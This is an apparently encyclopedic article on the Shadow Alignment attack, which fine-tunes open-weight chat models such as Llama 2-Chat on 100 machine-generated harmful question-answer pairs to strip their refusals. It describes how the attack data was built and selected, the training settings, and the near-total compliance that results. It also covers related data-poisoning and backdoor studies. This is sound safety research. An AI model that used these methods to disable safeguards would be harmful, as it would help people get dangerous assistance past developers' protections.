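# The Shadow Alignment Attack on Safety-Trained Language Models

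## How language models were made safe in 2023, and what open weights allow

Shadow Alignment is an attack that removes the safety training from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by training the model a little further. The name comes from *Shadow Alignment*, a paper that Yang, Wang and five other researchers in California and Shanghai published in October 2023. They reported that 100 examples were enough to make models from five organisations answer questions that the models' developers had trained them to decline. The attack relies on changing the model rather than on wording questions cleverly, and by 2023 anyone with suitable hardware could change a growing number of capable models.

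A language model is a large mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A chatbot builds its reply by picking tokens one at a time from those probabilities. Numbers called weights determine the function's behaviour. Llama 2, the model family that Meta released in July 2023, came in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Training means adjusting the weights, and in 2023 developers trained models in stages.

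### From predicting text to declining requests

Pretraining comes first and is by far the most expensive stage. Developers run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe pretraining on 2 trillion tokens, which took 3.3 million hours of processor time for the whole family of models. They left out some websites that hold a lot of personal information but did no further filtering, and their classifier flagged about 0.2% of the documents as probably toxic. They kept such text because an unfiltered model is useful for more tasks, such as detecting hate speech, and needed fewer examples in the safety training that followed. The later stages train the model in how to reply but do not go back and remove that text.

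A pretrained model is a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with three more questions, because questions on web pages are often followed by others. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They trained a model called InstructGPT at OpenAI to address this mismatch, and their approach became standard.

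It starts with instruction tuning. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developers train the model to produce answers like them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this and a team of some 40 contractors. Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF. Contractors compare several answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer (33,000 prompts at OpenAI), and from these judgements the developers train a second network, the reward model, to give any answer a score. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the reward model's loss in the Llama 2 work is at bottom

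−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where r is the score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead of the other. In the last step the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever scores well. The effect on ordinary usefulness was large. OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times its size.

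None of this produces refusals by itself. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that they usually did what the user asked even when that could cause harm, and noted that the same techniques could teach a model to refuse. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic did this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They gathered two sets of comparisons. For one, crowdworkers asked for help with everyday tasks and picked the more helpful of two replies. For the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two, so that the researchers knew what to train against. The two aims conflicted, and a reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. A reward model trained on a mixture of both favored helpful replies to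 ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Assistants trained for helpfulness alone were far easier to provoke into harmful replies.

Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version of Llama 2, had the most fully documented safety training of any open model of its time. Its general tuning used 27,540 written examples and over 1.4 million comparisons between responses, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. For safety training, annotators wrote provocative prompts and safe replies to them. After a few thousand of these examples, the team switched to comparisons because the model had picked up the pattern quickly. They also had the model answer difficult prompts with a preamble telling it to be responsible, then trained it to give the same answers without the preamble. In one experiment, they kept the helpfulness data at about 900,000 samples and raised the safety data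 in steps to about 100,000, which improved safety scores while helpfulness scores stayed level.

More than 350 people then spent months trying to make the models misbehave. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of successful prompts per tester per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45. On a standard test of toxic language, the share of the 70-billion-parameter model's outputs that were toxic fell from 24.6% before tuning to 0.01% after. Touvron and colleagues were right to hedge their results, since they had tested only in English, on roughly 2,000 hostile prompts, against content standards that probably favoured their own model. Every test also used a model whose weights were as Meta had left them, a limit the researchers did not dwell on.

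### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and instruction tuning is one use of it. Each example pairs a question q with a target answer a. Training looks for weights θ that make the following sum, the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = − Σ log p(a | q; θ)

Here p(a | q; θ) is the probability that the model with weights θ answers question q with exactly a, and the sum runs over all the examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the same loss with a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) before the question. They also write the new weights as θ + Δθ, which shows that training solves for a change to an existing model. The logarithm is close to 0 for a probability near 1 and a large negative number for a tiny probability, so the loss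 is small when the model gives the target answers high probability.

An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. In a hypothetical example, a safety-trained model gives the three tokens of a target answer probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.8. The first is low because the model opens nearly every reply to this question with a refusal. The answer's probability is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.008. Its loss, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is about 4.83, of which the first token contributes 3.91. If further training raises the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer's probability rises to 0.432 and its loss falls to 0.84. Because the probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to 1, the combined probability of every other opening, including refusals, falls from 0.98 to 0.4.

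The formula is the same whatever the answer is about. Meta's team used this loss to teach Llama 2-Chat to decline, and an attacker can use it with different answers to teach the model to comply. The formula also covers only the questions in the training set, so it takes an experiment to find out how far the change spreads to other questions and how it affects the model's other skills.

Training every weight in this way is called full fine-tuning, and it needs a lot of memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that needs less because it leaves the original weights unchanged. For a matrix W₀, one of the large rectangular tables that hold a model's weights, LoRA trains two thin matrices B and A, and the model computes with W₀ + BA in place of W₀. In GPT-3, W₀ can measure 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million numbers. If B and A are 2 wide on their short side, they hold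 about 49,000 numbers between them, and Hu and colleagues found that a width of one or two could be enough. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. On GPT-3, the method cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Afterwards the user can add BA into W₀ permanently to get an ordinary model, or keep it as a separate file of about 35 megabytes and share that. Yang and colleagues used full fine-tuning throughout, but LoRA matters here because it let people with modest equipment modify large models.

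### Prompts, hosted services and downloaded weights

Until mid-2023, most research on defeating safety training concerned jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that a model answers requests it would normally decline. Yang and colleagues' survey lists collections of such prompts from online communities, and others that researchers had found by automated search and that worked on several models. A jailbreak doesn't change the weights, so the next user gets a model with the same refusals, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can train against a jailbreak once it has seen it. A change to the weights affects every later conversation and needs no special wording. Qi and colleagues observed that the safety methods of the period restrained a model at the time of use. This can work when users can only send prompts to a model and cannot alter it.

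By late summer 2023, many users could do more than type prompts to a model. They had one of two further kinds of access, the first of which was hosted fine-tuning. In August, OpenAI began to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The customer uploads examples, OpenAI trains the model on its own machines, and the customer can then use the result but never receives the weights. According to Qi and colleagues, the only training setting customers could control was the number of passes through the data. OpenAI said in its announcement, *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, that it ran all training data through its moderation tool and a filter based on GPT-4 to preserve the model's safety features. A host can also test the finished model and close a customer's account.

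The second form was open weights, which anyone can download, run and change. The user chooses the training data, the loss and the number of passes, and can train the model on a machine with no connection to the developer. Meta released Llama 2 with a licence and an acceptable use policy, which rely on users to comply, along with a guide to responsible use and sample code for basic filters. Touvron and colleagues argued that openness would let many more people find and repair faults, spread expertise beyond a few large firms, spare others the cost of pretraining, and give small businesses something to build on. They acknowledged that some users have bad intentions, and answered that they had tuned the models to avoid topics such as bioterrorism and cybercrime, a safeguard that works only while the tuning remains intact.

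Ouyang and colleagues had already described this dilemma in 2022. They wrote that harmful uses of an open model are hard to limit without regulation, while keeping models within a few organisations excludes most people. They added that hosted access allows monitoring and the removal of abusers, but reduces transparency and concentrates power. A few researchers were looking for a technical solution, such as "self-destructing" models that would resist training for harmful purposes.

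### What researchers believed by mid-2023

In May 2023 a team led from Meta published *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which suggested that much of the expensive tuning was unnecessary. The team fine-tuned a pretrained 65-billion-weight LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, on just 1,000 examples, with no human comparisons or reinforcement learning. They chose 750 examples from question-and-answer sites and other forums for quality and variety, and compiled the other 250 by hand. On 300 test prompts, human judges found the resulting model's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. The model also beat a copy of the same base model trained on 52,000 lower-quality examples. It could hold a conversation even though its training examples contained none, and adding 30 dialogues made it much better at this.

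This led the team to propose the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. The experiment showed that a small, careful set of examples can produce answers that people like, but it did not measure how much of a model's knowledge comes from each stage. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies never established how far alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) finds the hypothesis's central terms, including "knowledge" and "capabilities", too loosely defined to settle the dispute. The practical lesson still spread quickly in 2023, when Touvron and colleagues cited LIMA in setting aside millions of third-party examples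 in favour of 27,540 of their own.

LIMA also reported a smaller finding on safety. Only 13 of its 1,000 training examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a request, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, though to only six of the ten with malicious intent. Thirty prompts is a very small sample, but the result suggested that a handful of examples can teach a model to refuse fairly often.

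In June 2023, *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* examined whether a small number of training examples could also do damage. Shu and colleagues (2023) called instruction tuning's need for so few examples a "double-edged sword". They considered an attacker who can add examples to someone else's training set but cannot access the model or control its training. They mixed altered examples into a set of 52,000, at rates from 1% to 10%, using answers that another language model had been instructed to write. In one experiment the answers mentioned a fast-food chain, and in the other they refused harmless questions with plausible excuses. Models trained on the mixture showed both behaviors, even on questions from a different source, while the general quality of their writing barely suffered. Among the models in the main experiment, the larger ones were more likely to mention the brand.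 The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was less affected than two older models of about its size, as long as the altered share was 5% or below. Others found similar weaknesses around the same time. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) credits Wan and colleagues with planting hidden triggers using as few as 100 altered examples.

Yang and colleagues named the work of Shu's team as the closest to their own, but the two differ considerably. Shu and colleagues started from pretrained models that had no safety training, and one of the two habits they implanted was refusing too much. Their attacker had to hide malicious examples among tens of thousands of honest ones, whereas someone who has downloaded a model can choose every example and has nobody to hide them from. Shu's team also had not tested whether a small set of examples written to undo refusals would work on a model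 like Llama 2-Chat, which was developed with some 100,000 safety samples and months of hostile testing.

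## How the Shadow Alignment attack was built, October 2023

Yang and six colleagues from the University of California, Santa Barbara, Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory ran that test. Reviewers questioned them about the paper in autumn 2023 on OpenReview, a public site for peer review. In May 2024 the team presented the work as a poster at a workshop on secure and trustworthy language models at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

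By then the experiments covered nine models, up from eight. The original eight all had open weights, and the attack's design assumes an attacker who controls the training. According to the press report *Generative AI can easily be made malicious despite guardrails, say scholars* (2023), reviewers had asked whether the attack mattered for models whose weights stay private. The team responded by sending its 100 examples to OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

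### The assumed attacker

The attacker has a copy of the weights, little money and no staff to write or label examples. They want a model that answers forbidden questions and remains good at everything else. Overly aggressive training can stop a model from refusing by damaging it so badly that it writes nonsense, which would make it of little use to a criminal.

Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, describe the same kind of attacker in more detail. Their attacker wants a model that follows harmful instructions directly, without elaborate prompts. Training one from scratch would take too much data and computing power, so the attacker removes the refusals from a model somebody else has trained. They add that the developer cannot intervene once the weights are public, so any protection has to be in place before release.

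Meta also published the base version of Llama 2, which has only been pretrained and has no safety training to remove. Yang's team attacked the chat models instead for two reasons. The practical reason was that a chat model can already follow instructions and hold a conversation, so an attacker doesn't have to train those skills. The second was that the study was meant to find out whether existing safety training protects a model that anyone can modify, which the team could not have learned by attacking a base model.

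An attacker could instead have started from the base model, which had no trained refusals to remove, but would have needed a larger and more carefully written training set. The LIMA experiment had turned a base model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 examples, ten times as many as Shadow Alignment used. Making a chat model's refusals impossible to remove would not prevent this approach if the developer also published the base model.

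The reviewers also asked how the attack differed from earlier work on backdoors, in which an attacker trains a model to misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. In a reply quoted in the press report, the authors said that their attack needs no trigger and "works for any harmful inputs". Their evidence covers only questions from a fixed list of areas, so it doesn't support "any", but the distinction is sound. After Shadow Alignment, a model generally answers harmful requests from anyone, whereas a model with a backdoor still refuses people who don't use the trigger.

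### Writing the examples without people

Yang's team needed pairs of forbidden questions and compliant answers, and had language models write both. They based the questions on OpenAI's usage policy, which at the time listed prohibited uses of its models. An earlier study of jailbreaks had sorted the policy into 13 areas, and the team adopted that list. They gave GPT-4 the description of each area and had it write questions that the policy would bar it from answering. After removing duplicates, they had 11,692 questions, an average of about 900 per area.

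This was quick, but it defined "forbidden" by OpenAI's rules as GPT-4 interpreted them, and the developers of the attacked models had their own rules. Before any tampering, the two Llama 2 models answered none of the test questions. Falcon, a model from Abu Dhabi, answered about a quarter, so some of the questions had apparently never been off limits for some of the models.

GPT-4 would have declined most of the questions, so the team took the answers from an older model in the GPT-3 family, which had much weaker safeguards. This produced 23,384 question-and-answer pairs, two for each question. The older model was also less capable than GPT-4, and its answers probably added little to what a model like Llama 2 had already learned in pretraining, but they could supply a pattern of answering such questions instead of refusing them.

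The last step was to choose a small set of pairs from the pool. Machine-written questions often repeat one another in slightly different words, so a small random sample could easily contain several near-copies. To avoid this, Yang's team used clustering. One program converts each text into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, and a second program groups the lists that are close together. Choosing from different groups gives a small set that covers a wide range. The team made sets of 50, 100, 500 and 2,000 pairs this way to measure how the effect grew with the amount of data. The 100-pair set behind the paper's headline result is about 0.4% of the pool.

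### What the training set left out

The researchers excluded three of the 13 areas from training: illegal activity, hate speech and malware. They also set aside 200 questions for testing. Answering the training questions would show only that a model had memorized the answers. If it also answers questions about malware after training on other subjects, the training has weakened refusal in general.

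Ten areas remained for training:

- physical harm
- economic harm
- fraud
- pornography
- political lobbying
- violations of privacy
- legal opinions
- financial advice
- health advice
- high-risk government decisions

Several of these areas were mild. OpenAI restricted legal, financial and health advice because its models had no special training for it and a qualified person ought to check the results. Lawyers, financial advisers and doctors give such advice every day. Political lobbying included writing large volumes of campaign material. Even the harsher-sounding areas included milder activities, such as gambling and payday loans under economic harm, and plagiarism and spam under fraud. If each area supplied an equal share of the 100 examples, 40 of them came from lobbying and the three kinds of advice.

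Yang and colleagues nonetheless call the whole set "malicious examples", which overstates what part of it contained. But even the mild examples went somewhat against Llama 2's safety training. Touvron and colleagues had listed unqualified medical, financial and legal advice as one of three broad kinds of risk that their annotators covered. For such requests, the guidelines asked annotators to address any immediate danger, explain the risks and then give further information where possible, without requiring a flat refusal.

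The mild examples alone cannot account for the result either. The training areas included scams, disinformation and physical harm, which in OpenAI's policy includes weapons development and encouragement of self-harm. To find out how much variety mattered, the team ran a separate experiment that kept the number of examples at 100 and drew them from two, four, eight or ten areas. It did not compare mild areas with severe ones.

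Some of the three held-out areas are better tests than others. OpenAI described illegal activity in a single sentence with no further detail, and much fraud is illegal, as are many violations of privacy. Training a model on fraud therefore exposes it to questions very close to some of those under "illegal activity". Malware and hate speech overlap less with the training areas, so compliance there is better evidence that the change had spread beyond them.

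### The eight models

The team attacked chat models from five organisations. The table's third column gives the amount of safety data the team credited to each, and the last column divides that amount by the attack's 100 examples.

| Developer | Models, with billions of weights | Safety data | Safety examples per attack example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2-Chat, 7 and 13 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
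| Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon-Instruct, 7 | unknown | unknown |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | InternLM-Chat, 7 | 70,000 | 700 |
| Baichuan | Baichuan 2-Chat, 7 and 13 | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Large Model Systems Organization | Vicuna 1.5, 7 and 13 | 125,000 | 1,250 |

The eight models cover a wide range for a study of that date, and they include one from one of the authors' own institutions. But they are less varied than their number suggests. Vicuna 1.5 is a fine-tuned Llama 2, so half of the models share the same pretraining. All eight have 7 or 13 billion weights, and the team did not attack the 70-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat. The figures for safety data are also uneven in quality. Vicuna's 125,000 is the size of its whole tuning set, which consists of conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, none of them written to teach safety.

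### How long the training lasted

The researchers used full fine-tuning, making 25 passes through the 100 pairs for the 7-billion-weight models and 15 for the larger ones. They reported a batch size of 128, which is the number of examples the program processes before each update to the weights.

These settings do not fit with another part of the paper. For N examples, a batch size of B and E passes, the number of updates to the weights is

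E × ⌈N / B⌉

where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A set of 100 fits inside one batch of 128, so each pass produces a single update. That makes 25 updates for the smaller models and 15 for the larger ones. Yet in the appendix, beside graphs of the loss during training, the authors write that 100 to 200 steps are enough for the loss to settle. A step normally means one update, and the stated settings would have ended the training long before the hundredth.

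There are at least three possible explanations. The real batch may have been smaller than 128. For a 7-billion-weight model, 100 to 200 updates in 25 passes would mean batches of roughly 12 to 25 examples. The graphs may also come from runs on the larger training sets. By the same formula, 500 examples give 100 updates for the smaller models and 60 for the larger, and 2,000 examples give 400 and 240. Alternatively, the software may have split each batch into portions to save memory and counted every portion as a step. The paper does not state beside the graphs how many examples those runs used.

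The discrepancy does not undermine the main finding, since the team tested the finished models, not the training curves, but it makes the experiment harder to repeat exactly. It also matters to anyone who builds a safeguard and describes its strength by the number of updates it can withstand, because 200 updates is a much higher standard than 25.

### What the attack cost

Yang and colleagues report that the attack required 100 examples and one GPU hour, which is one hour on a single graphics processor of the kind used to train models. Llama 2's safety training used roughly 100,000 samples, about a thousand times as many as the attack.

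That ratio compares different kinds of data. Most of Meta's safety data consisted of comparisons between two replies. Only 18% of these paired a safe reply with an unsafe one, while both replies were safe in 47% and both unsafe in 35%, so much of the data taught the reward model finer distinctions than whether to refuse. Each attack example was a complete answer for the model to imitate. The 100 examples also came from a pool of 23,384 pairs. Counting the whole pool, the attacker had nearly a quarter as many items as Meta, though machines wrote the attacker's data and Meta paid people for its own. An attacker has to build the set only once. The team used the same 100 examples unchanged on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and anyone who obtained them could do the same.

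The gap in computing time is far larger. Touvron and colleagues reported 184,320 GPU hours for pretraining the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and 368,640 for the 13-billion-weight version, or about 21 and 42 years on a single GPU. Pretraining gave the models their knowledge and command of language, which an attacker gets without repeating that work by starting from someone else's model. The models' refusals came from safety tuning, so comparing the computing time needed to remove refusals with the time needed to add them would require the hours Meta spent on that stage. Meta's published total covers only pretraining.

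The figure of one GPU hour is better read as a total, which several processors could use up together in a few minutes. Full fine-tuning keeps the weights in memory along with several other numbers for each of them, and for a model with 13 billion weights this normally takes more than the 80 gigabytes on the best cards of 2023. Machines with several processors were easy to rent that year, but the attack as Yang's team ran it was not practical on a home computer.

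Later attacks have needed less computing time and less data. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, used a single GPU to remove the safety training from the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in one minute and from the 70-billion-weight version in 30 minutes. Microsoft (2026) reported that one prompt, with no example answer attached, was enough to undo the safety training of 15 models. That method is not directly comparable with Shadow Alignment, because the model under attack writes its own answers during training and the process scores them repeatedly, but it removes the need to collect harmful answers.

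## What the altered models did

After training on the 100 examples, all eight models answered almost every forbidden question in the test. Yang and colleagues picked the 200 test questions at random from the three held-out areas: illegal activity, hate speech and malware. They measured each model's violation rate, the share of questions it answered instead of refusing.

Some replies were hard to classify because a model called a request illegal and then helped with it anyway. The researchers used automatic rules to sort replies, then read the remaining ones themselves. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so they had each model answer every question three times and averaged the results.

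### Refusals before and after the attack

The last column of the table converts the final rate into a number of questions.

| Model, with billions of weights | Violation rate before | Violation rate after | Still refused, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, 7 | 0.0% | 98.5% | 3 |
| Llama 2-Chat, 13 | 0.0% | 99.5% | 1 |
| Falcon-Instruct, 7 | 25.5% | 99.0% | 2 |
| InternLM-Chat, 7 | 14.0% | 99.0% | 2 |
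| Baichuan 2-Chat, 7 | 18.0% | 98.0% | 4 |
| Baichuan 2-Chat, 13 | 19.0% | 99.5% | 1 |
| Vicuna 1.5, 7 | 18.0% | 99.5% | 1 |
| Vicuna 1.5, 13 | 8.0% | 98.5% | 3 |

Before the attack, each model answered between 0 and 51 of the 200 questions. Afterwards, the eight models together refused 17 times in 1,600 responses. The change is too large to be due to chance, and memorised answers cannot explain it because the questions were held out from training.

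The team did not publish separate rates for the three areas, which would have been useful because illegal activity and fraud overlap. But the totals make a low rate in any area unlikely. If the 200 questions were divided about evenly and all four of the smaller Baichuan 2's remaining refusals concerned malware, that model would still have answered about 94% of the malware questions. The change clearly spread beyond the subjects in the training set.

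These figures do not show which model was most resistant, because the gap between one remaining refusal and four is small enough to be due to chance. InternLM had 70,000 safety examples and Baichuan 2 had 200,000, yet both ended up at about 99%. Extra safety data may give no protection against this attack, or 100 attack examples may have been enough to hide any difference between the models. Testing all eight models with 10 or 20 attack examples would have helped to settle this.

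The larger Vicuna refused 92% of the questions before the attack, even though it was trained without purpose-written safety data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that models trained on shared ChatGPT conversations inherit some of ChatGPT's refusals. They also made models considerably safer by mixing a few hundred safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions, so small amounts of data can evidently add refusals as well as remove them.

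The two Llama 2 models scored a perfect 0 before the attack, but a sample of 200 cannot show that a model never complies. If a model answers a share p of all such questions, the chance that it answers none of 200 is

(1 − p)²⁰⁰

The chance of a perfect score falls to 5% when p, the true rate of answering forbidden questions, is about 1.5%. The test therefore rules out a rate above roughly 1.5% with 95% confidence, but it does not rule out lower rates. A model that answered one forbidden question in every 200 would still have a 37% chance of a perfect score. The bound also applies only to questions like the ones in the sample, which were all in plain English.

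The researchers' method of averaging the violation rates is unclear. Three runs of 200 questions produce 600 replies, so the averages should vary in steps of a sixth of a percentage point. Yet every rate in the paper is a whole or half percentage, as it would be for a single run of 200. The researchers may have rounded the averages or combined the three replies to each question into one verdict. Neither would change the main result, but they also did not report how much the rate varied between runs.

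### How many examples it took

The team varied the size of the training set for one model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. The violation rate rose from 0 to 93.0% with 50 examples, to 99.5% with 100, and to 100% with 500 or 2,000.

The altered model refused 14 of the 200 questions after training on 50 examples, one after 100, and none after 500. The improvement from 50 to 100 examples is too large to be explained by luck in the choice of questions, but the improvement from 100 to 500 depends on a single question. As with Llama 2's perfect refusals, the perfect scores don't establish a true rate of 100%, since 200 answers out of 200 are compatible with a rate as low as 98.5%. The team tried no fewer than 50 examples, and the attack already worked most of the time with 50, so the experiment doesn't show the minimum number needed.

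The sets differed in more than size. The researchers checked by hand that the answers in the 100-example set were meaningful, and corrected some grammar. They mention no such check for the other sets, so part of the gain over 50 examples could come from cleaner data. The larger sets probably also brought more training, because at the stated settings 500 examples produce four times as many weight updates as 100, and 2,000 produce sixteen times as many.

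Yang and colleagues tested the altered models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, and the scores fell as the training set grew. They published this result only as a graph and described it inconsistently, as the effect of more training passes in the text and of more examples in the caption. An attacker would still have had good reason to stop at around 100 examples, because going to 2,000 could raise the violation rate by at most half a percentage point and would make the model less truthful.

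The older GPT-3 model that wrote the training answers may be part of the cause. If its answers were less accurate than what Llama 2 would have written, training on more of them would reinforce wrong answers. Truthfulness on this test also seems to depend heavily on tuning, so another round could plausibly reduce it. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a comparison of instruction-tuning datasets, the pretrained 13-billion-weight LLaMA gave answers that were both truthful and informative 23.6% of the time, and 48.6% after tuning on a set of assistant conversations.

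### Ordinary abilities after the attack

The team tested all eight models on six standard benchmarks before and after the attack. The benchmarks cover factual knowledge across 57 subjects, school mathematics, difficult reasoning, questions in 11 languages, reading comprehension and physical common sense. The table shows the average of the six, the mathematics score, and the benchmark whose score changed most.

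| Model | Average, before → after | Mathematics, before → after | Largest change on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, 7 | 47.2 → 47.3 | 26.1 → 25.7 | comprehension, +4.7 |
| Llama 2-Chat, 13 | 55.8 → 55.1 | 43.1 → 40.6 | mathematics, −2.5 |
| Falcon-Instruct, 7 | 35.0 → 35.6 | 3.6 → 4.4 | reasoning, −6.4 |
| InternLM-Chat, 7 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 33.4 → 32.9 | reasoning, +5.5 |
| Baichuan 2-Chat, 7 | 49.1 → 48.4 | 33.2 → 32.4 | reasoning, +7.9 |
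| Baichuan 2-Chat, 13 | 57.1 → 57.5 | 57.3 → 54.3 | reasoning, +8.3 |
| Vicuna 1.5, 7 | 49.5 → 48.5 | 23.7 → 21.3 | mathematics, −2.4 |
| Vicuna 1.5, 13 | 55.1 → 55.0 | 37.5 → 36.1 | comprehension, +2.1 |

No average fell by more than one point, and half of them rose. On factual knowledge, every model stayed within half a point of its earlier score. These results are good evidence for the claim that the attack leaves general ability mostly intact.

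It holds less well for mathematics, where seven of the eight models got worse, by 1.6 points on average. The exception, Falcon, solved so few of the problems to begin with that its score could hardly fall. Falcon is a poor test of lasting damage more generally, because it scored 26% on the knowledge benchmark, about what guessing would achieve on questions with four options.

In some of the averages, larger gains and losses also cancel out. The smaller Baichuan 2 gained 7.9 points in reasoning but lost 6.3 in physical common sense and 4.7 on the multilingual questions. Yang and colleagues treat most such changes as negligible. They suggest that the gains came from the attack restoring some abilities that safety training had suppressed. The reasoning gain could also come from a change in answer format, because the benchmark gives credit only for answers that match the expected text exactly.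 A model that formats its final answer differently can gain or lose several points without reasoning any better or worse. The team did not test which explanation was right.

The benchmarks for knowledge, comprehension and common sense check only which of the possible answers the model assigns the highest probability, so the model does not have to write anything. To find out whether the altered models could still write good replies, the team gave them 780 ordinary requests from four collections, including the 300 test prompts from LIMA. GPT-4 compared the replies of the original and altered models, and a reward model scored them separately. Neither method showed an obvious difference. On the LIMA prompts, GPT-4's preferences matched those of a human annotator 95% of the time, which is good support for using it to judge replies to everyday requests.

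### Longer conversations and other languages

Every training example was a single question with a single answer, in English. Two annotators tested whether the effect lasted through a conversation. They took 30 held-out questions that the altered model had already answered unsafely and kept asking for more. The second reply was also unsafe in 28 of the 30 conversations. The number of unsafe replies dropped slightly at the third and fourth turns. The annotators stopped there because the conversations were nearing the maximum length the model could process.

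With only 30 conversations, the true rate at the second turn could be anywhere from about 78% to 99%. The researchers guess that the original chat training taught the models to hold a conversation, and that the attack changed what they were willing to say in one. This fits the LIMA experiment, in which a model trained on single exchanges could also hold a conversation.

For the language test, the team translated the 200 questions into Chinese and French with Google Translate and gave them to two of the altered models. The English figures come from the main test.

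| Model | English | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, 13, before | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.0% |
| Llama 2-Chat, 13, after | 99.5% | 98.5% | 92.5% |
| Baichuan 2-Chat, 13, before | 19.0% | 7.0% | 17.5% |
| Baichuan 2-Chat, 13, after | 99.5% | 88.0% | 97.0% |

The text of the paper gives the starting rates in Chinese and French as 19.0% and 17.5%, but in the paper's table those are the French rates of two different models. The table is more likely to be correct, since it matches the paper's figures for how many times each rate increased.

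The attack worked in both languages, although the training data contained no examples in either. More surprisingly, even before the attack Llama 2-Chat answered nearly a fifth of the 200 questions in translation, though it had refused all of them in English. Meta had tested the model's safety only in English, and these results suggest that its refusals were already weaker in other languages. The perfect score in English was also a weak guarantee, because the 1.5% bound held only for the questions as written, and translating them with a free service raised the answer rate far above it.

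Some of those violations may be borderline. In a French example from Yang and colleagues, the unaltered Llama 2-Chat agrees to help, switches to English halfway through, and then declines. Whether such a reply counts as a refusal depends on the team's rules for classifying replies, which it did not publish.

Baichuan 2 shows the opposite pattern. Its developer is Chinese, and before the attack the model was much stricter in Chinese than in English. After the attack, it still refused 24 of the 200 questions in Chinese, but only one in English. Safety training in one language may give some protection against an attack carried out in another, but this is only a reasonable guess because it rests on one model and one such language.

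### How harmful the answers were

The violation rate does not measure how harmful an answer is, so the two annotators also rated the replies of the altered 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm). They rated 76% of the replies as extremely harmful, 18% as very harmful, 4% as moderately harmful and 2% as slightly harmful.

Those numbers are alarming but hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues do not say what separates "very" from "extreme" harm or how often the two annotators agreed, and they do not describe either annotator as an expert in crime or computer security. The sample answers in the paper's appendix are often vague. One altered model, asked about expanding a nuclear arsenal, offers general remarks about what states do, including making their existing weapons safer. Another responds to a request about emotional manipulation mostly by explaining what it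 is. A reader might well call any answer to such questions extremely harmful, but that rating would reflect the request more than what anyone could do with the reply.

The automatic scores, which come from the experiment on variety, point in a very different direction. That experiment changed only how many areas the 100 training examples came from. The harm score of the altered Llama 2-Chat rose steadily from 0.0138 with two areas to 0.0153 with ten, while a score for how much people would like the replies fell from 0.977 to 0.961. The authors conclude that more variety makes the model more harmful and a little less pleasing. But the harm score with two areas was already 90% of the score with ten, and the increase of 0.0015 is hard to interpret without the unaltered model's score or any measure of random variation.

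These figures most likely come from OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier that gives a text a score between 0 and 1 in each of 11 categories, though Yang and colleagues do not name the tool beside them. They used the highest of the 11 scores as the measure of harm, as Bianchi's team did, and also took four sets of hostile instructions from that team. If that was the tool, a model whose answers people had mostly rated as extremely harmful scored less than 0.02.

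Part of the explanation is that, according to OpenAI's *Moderation*, the company's current guide to the tool, a score expresses the classifier's confidence that a text belongs to a category, not how severe the content is. The guide also warns that a refusal can set off the classifier if it discusses harmful material, so errors are possible in both directions.

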